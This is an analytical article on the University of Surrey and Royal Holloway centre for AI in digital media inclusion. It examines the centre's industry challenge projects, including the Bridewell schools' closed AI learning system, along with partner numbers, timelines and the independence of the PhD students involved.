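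Suppose a theatre wants deaf people to be able to enjoy its improvised comedy. That goal is too broad for a short project, so staff might help the theatre narrow it to whether phone captions can keep up with unscripted lines. One student could test speech recognition on recordings of the show. Another could observe how often people look down at the phone and miss a visual joke, and a law student could check that the performers have agreed to be recorded.

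At the end, the theatre gets a report, a design plan, a prototype (a rough working version) or a proof of concept (a test of whether the idea can work). The centre runs challenges every autumn and spring, so the theatre may be able to continue in the next round.

Students work on challenges alongside their own PhDs. In their 2024 slides, the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI and StoryFutures called challenges an "add-on" to the core research. They planned to design and fund each challenge jointly with partners, and to keep a list of ideas for future ones. The slides don't include the amount a partner would pay.

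The centre also matches partners with one another. Before the centre's second year began, O'Neill's *UKRI CDT in AI for Digital Media Inclusion* invited companies to a day at Google's AI Playground in Shoreditch, London. Students' first-year projects were on show in the morning, followed by 90 minutes of "speed collaboration meetings". The organisers asked everyone to sign a non-disclosure agreement and to fill in a profile beforehand, so that they could match people by interests and capacity.

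That agreement may conflict with the 2024 plan for teams to publish their results and release them as open source where possible. The two are compatible if the agreement covers only what companies reveal about their own business. But so far, Surrey's page for partners has videos and quotations from the projects, and no reports or code.

### A week or six months?

Surrey tells partners that students often produce "something concrete within a week", which is a different measure from the three to six months that the slides gave for a challenge.

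The one-week figure comes from a testimonial by Final Pixel, a company that films actors in front of screens showing computer-generated scenery. It was impressed that the students could absorb a lot of information and "spit something out in a week's time". Final Pixel was one of the pilot partners that helped design the method, so it may have been describing an early trial. In either case, a week seems to be the time for producing a first set of ideas.

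A whole challenge was planned to last three to six months. Surrey now says only that challenges are "time-boxed", meaning they have a fixed time limit. With two rounds a year, a three-month challenge would fit comfortably, but a six-month one would run into the next round. A new partner can probably expect some ideas within a week or two and finished work after a few months.

### The Bridewell learning system

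Surrey says the centre has coordinated 13 challenge projects but doesn't list them all. It names the BBC, Nationwide, Bridewell schools, RNID and Boomtown festival among the partners in a recent round. Bridewell's project is by far the best documented because the schools have written about it themselves.

One of Surrey's captions misleadingly calls this partner "Bridewell Hospital". Bridewell Royal Hospital is an old charitable foundation, not a medical hospital, and its three independent schools together teach children aged 2 to 18. King Edward's Witley's *Hearts and Minds at the Cutting Edge of Learning* lists the schools as King Edward's Witley, Barrow Hills and Longacre.

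Year 8 pupils at Barrow Hills, aged 12 and 13, spent 2025 working with PhD students from both universities. According to King Edward's Witley, the pupils helped develop an AI system meant to strengthen critical thinking and knowledge in subjects such as English and science. The schools call the system "closed", which usually means that only approved users can use it and what they type isn't shared outside it. Pupils and teachers across the schools now use it.

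It is less clear who built which parts of the system. Surrey describes the PhD students as co-developers. The school credits the development to Olivier Hinds, a former pupil who founded the company United Projects, and says John Towers of the Bridewell foundation led the work. Perhaps the PhD students mainly did research and design with the pupils, and Hinds wrote most of the software. That would still be useful training, but it would make the working product weaker evidence of what a student team can build in a few months.

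In spring 2026 the pupils demonstrated the system to chairs of governors from across Surrey and took their questions. The chair of the Surrey Governors Forum called the pupils "deeply impressive". This is decent evidence that they understood the system and had a real part in it. The school also says the system supports "accelerated critical thinking", but the demonstration isn't evidence of that. The system could even weaken critical thinking, because pupils may think of fewer questions themselves if the AI supplies all the good ones. One test would be to compare essays that pupils write without AI, before and after a term of using the system, with essays from a similar class that hasn't used it. The school reports no such comparison.

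The next phase, which began that spring, is closer to the centre's subject. The researchers and schools plan to profile pupils' learning differences and study how teacher-led AI could adapt lessons to those differences. A profile of a child's difficulties is much more sensitive than an English essay, so keeping the system closed will matter more than in the first phase.

### The other projects

RNID, the national charity for deaf people, and Boomtown, a music festival near Winchester, appear together in one of the centre's videos, so they may have shared a project. A festival is a natural place to study access for deaf people because of its loud music, crowds and hard-to-hear announcements. But Surrey's page doesn't describe a finished product or a test with deaf festival-goers.

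Surrey doesn't say what problem the BBC's project addressed or what came of it. Nationwide, a building society, said that the team led it to "something that we would never have considered", but didn't say what. It also concluded that no industry could solve the problem alone. Digital inclusion is relevant to a building society because a customer who can't use a banking app may have no branch nearby.

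Final Pixel reports the most concrete result, a grant to develop a proof of concept after exploring an idea with the students. It said it wouldn't have had the confidence to apply otherwise. The grant is better evidence than praise because someone outside the partnership judged the idea worth funding. Final Pixel doesn't name the funder, the amount or the idea. Since the grant was to develop the proof of concept, the students had probably helped to find and assess the idea but hadn't built it.

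### Fifty partners or a hundred

Royal Holloway says the centre works with "50+ organisations" and lists 53 inaugural partners. They include broadcasters (the BBC and Channel 4), technology companies such as NVIDIA, Samsung and Sony Europe, and small studios that make immersive theatre and virtual reality. The list also includes the media regulator Ofcom, Surrey County Council and several trade bodies. Blesma, a charity for veterans who have lost limbs, is one of the few partners that represent disabled people.

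Two of the 53 are individuals, David Puttnam and the television executive Peter Bazalgette. Puttnam promised the centre continuing support, which is valuable but different from bringing students a problem to solve.

By July 2026 the number had apparently doubled. The University of Surrey claims "more than one hundred challenge partners" in its entry for the centre in the directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities. The entry names 49 outside organisations, all of which were on the inaugural list except Synamedia, a video-technology company. It omits RNID, Nationwide, Boomtown and Bridewell, which have all taken part in challenges. The list is therefore probably out of date, and the total may well be right if it counts everyone who has come to an event or offered a problem.

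The hundred partners can't each have run a project, since that would mean nearly eight partners to each of the 13 projects. Thirteen organisations have a known part in the challenges or the pilot: the five from the recent round, the seven pilot partners that Royal Holloway names (IBM, Channel 4, Nexus Studios, Anagram, Synamedia, Final Pixel and English Heritage), and Samsung, which Royal Holloway quotes as a pilot partner. The match with the number of projects is probably a coincidence, because Bridewell has had two phases and helping to design the method needn't have involved a full project.

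The centre chose the favourable testimonials on its pages, but they still show what partners valued. Samsung, which makes devices and sees only the last stage of broadcasting, valued meeting companies from other parts of the business. Channel 4 liked the way researchers combined ideas of commercial value with work on inclusion. Neither company mentions a product that it went on to use. Bridewell returned as a partner, which is stronger evidence than a quotation because it is harder to select for effect.

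### What partners add to a PhD, and what they cost

An industry partner can give students things that are hard to get in a university, such as real users and real deadlines. It can also tell them early that an idea won't work. For example, a student who has designed captions for a quiet laboratory would learn a lot from trying them at a festival.

Royal Holloway overstates the model's novelty by calling it "ground-breaking". In the same 2023 UKRI competition, Nottingham proposed short "sprint projects" set and evaluated by partners, and Edinburgh proposed having groups of students work with outside organisations. The Surrey centre's focus on inclusion is more distinctive than its method.

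The time students spend on challenges depends on how many they do and for how many hours a week, and the centre publishes neither figure. If a student does one a year, working one day a week for three months each time, that takes about 52 days over four years, or roughly 6% of the working time. Two days a week for six months would take 208 days, which is most of the extra year these students get compared with a three-year PhD. The lighter workload seems clearly worthwhile, but the heavier one would be hard to justify unless the work also fed into the thesis.

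The challenges are separate from the thesis, so a student still has a PhD to write if a partner loses interest or wants the results kept private. But industry also influences the thesis, because the centre sets the project areas in response to industry's problems.

Some students have closer ties to industry. Fleeting, who studies why under-25s avoid the news, is also AI Delivery Director at the newspaper publisher Reach, and represented the company on two panels at a conference in Athens, according to the University of Surrey's *Impact and news*. The job must give Fleeting a good knowledge of newsrooms. It could also make some findings awkward, such as that young readers dislike something publishers depend on for income. The usual protections are to declare the job in publications and to agree at the start that the student may publish the results whatever they show.

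Inviting partners to bring problems for AI to solve also limits independence, in a subtler way. Sometimes the best answer will be a sign-language interpreter, a clearer script or a bigger font. A good team should be free to tell the partner so, and Surrey does count a written report as a valid result. But a prototype makes a much more exciting video than such a report, and the students know that the centre will show their work to the next set of partners.
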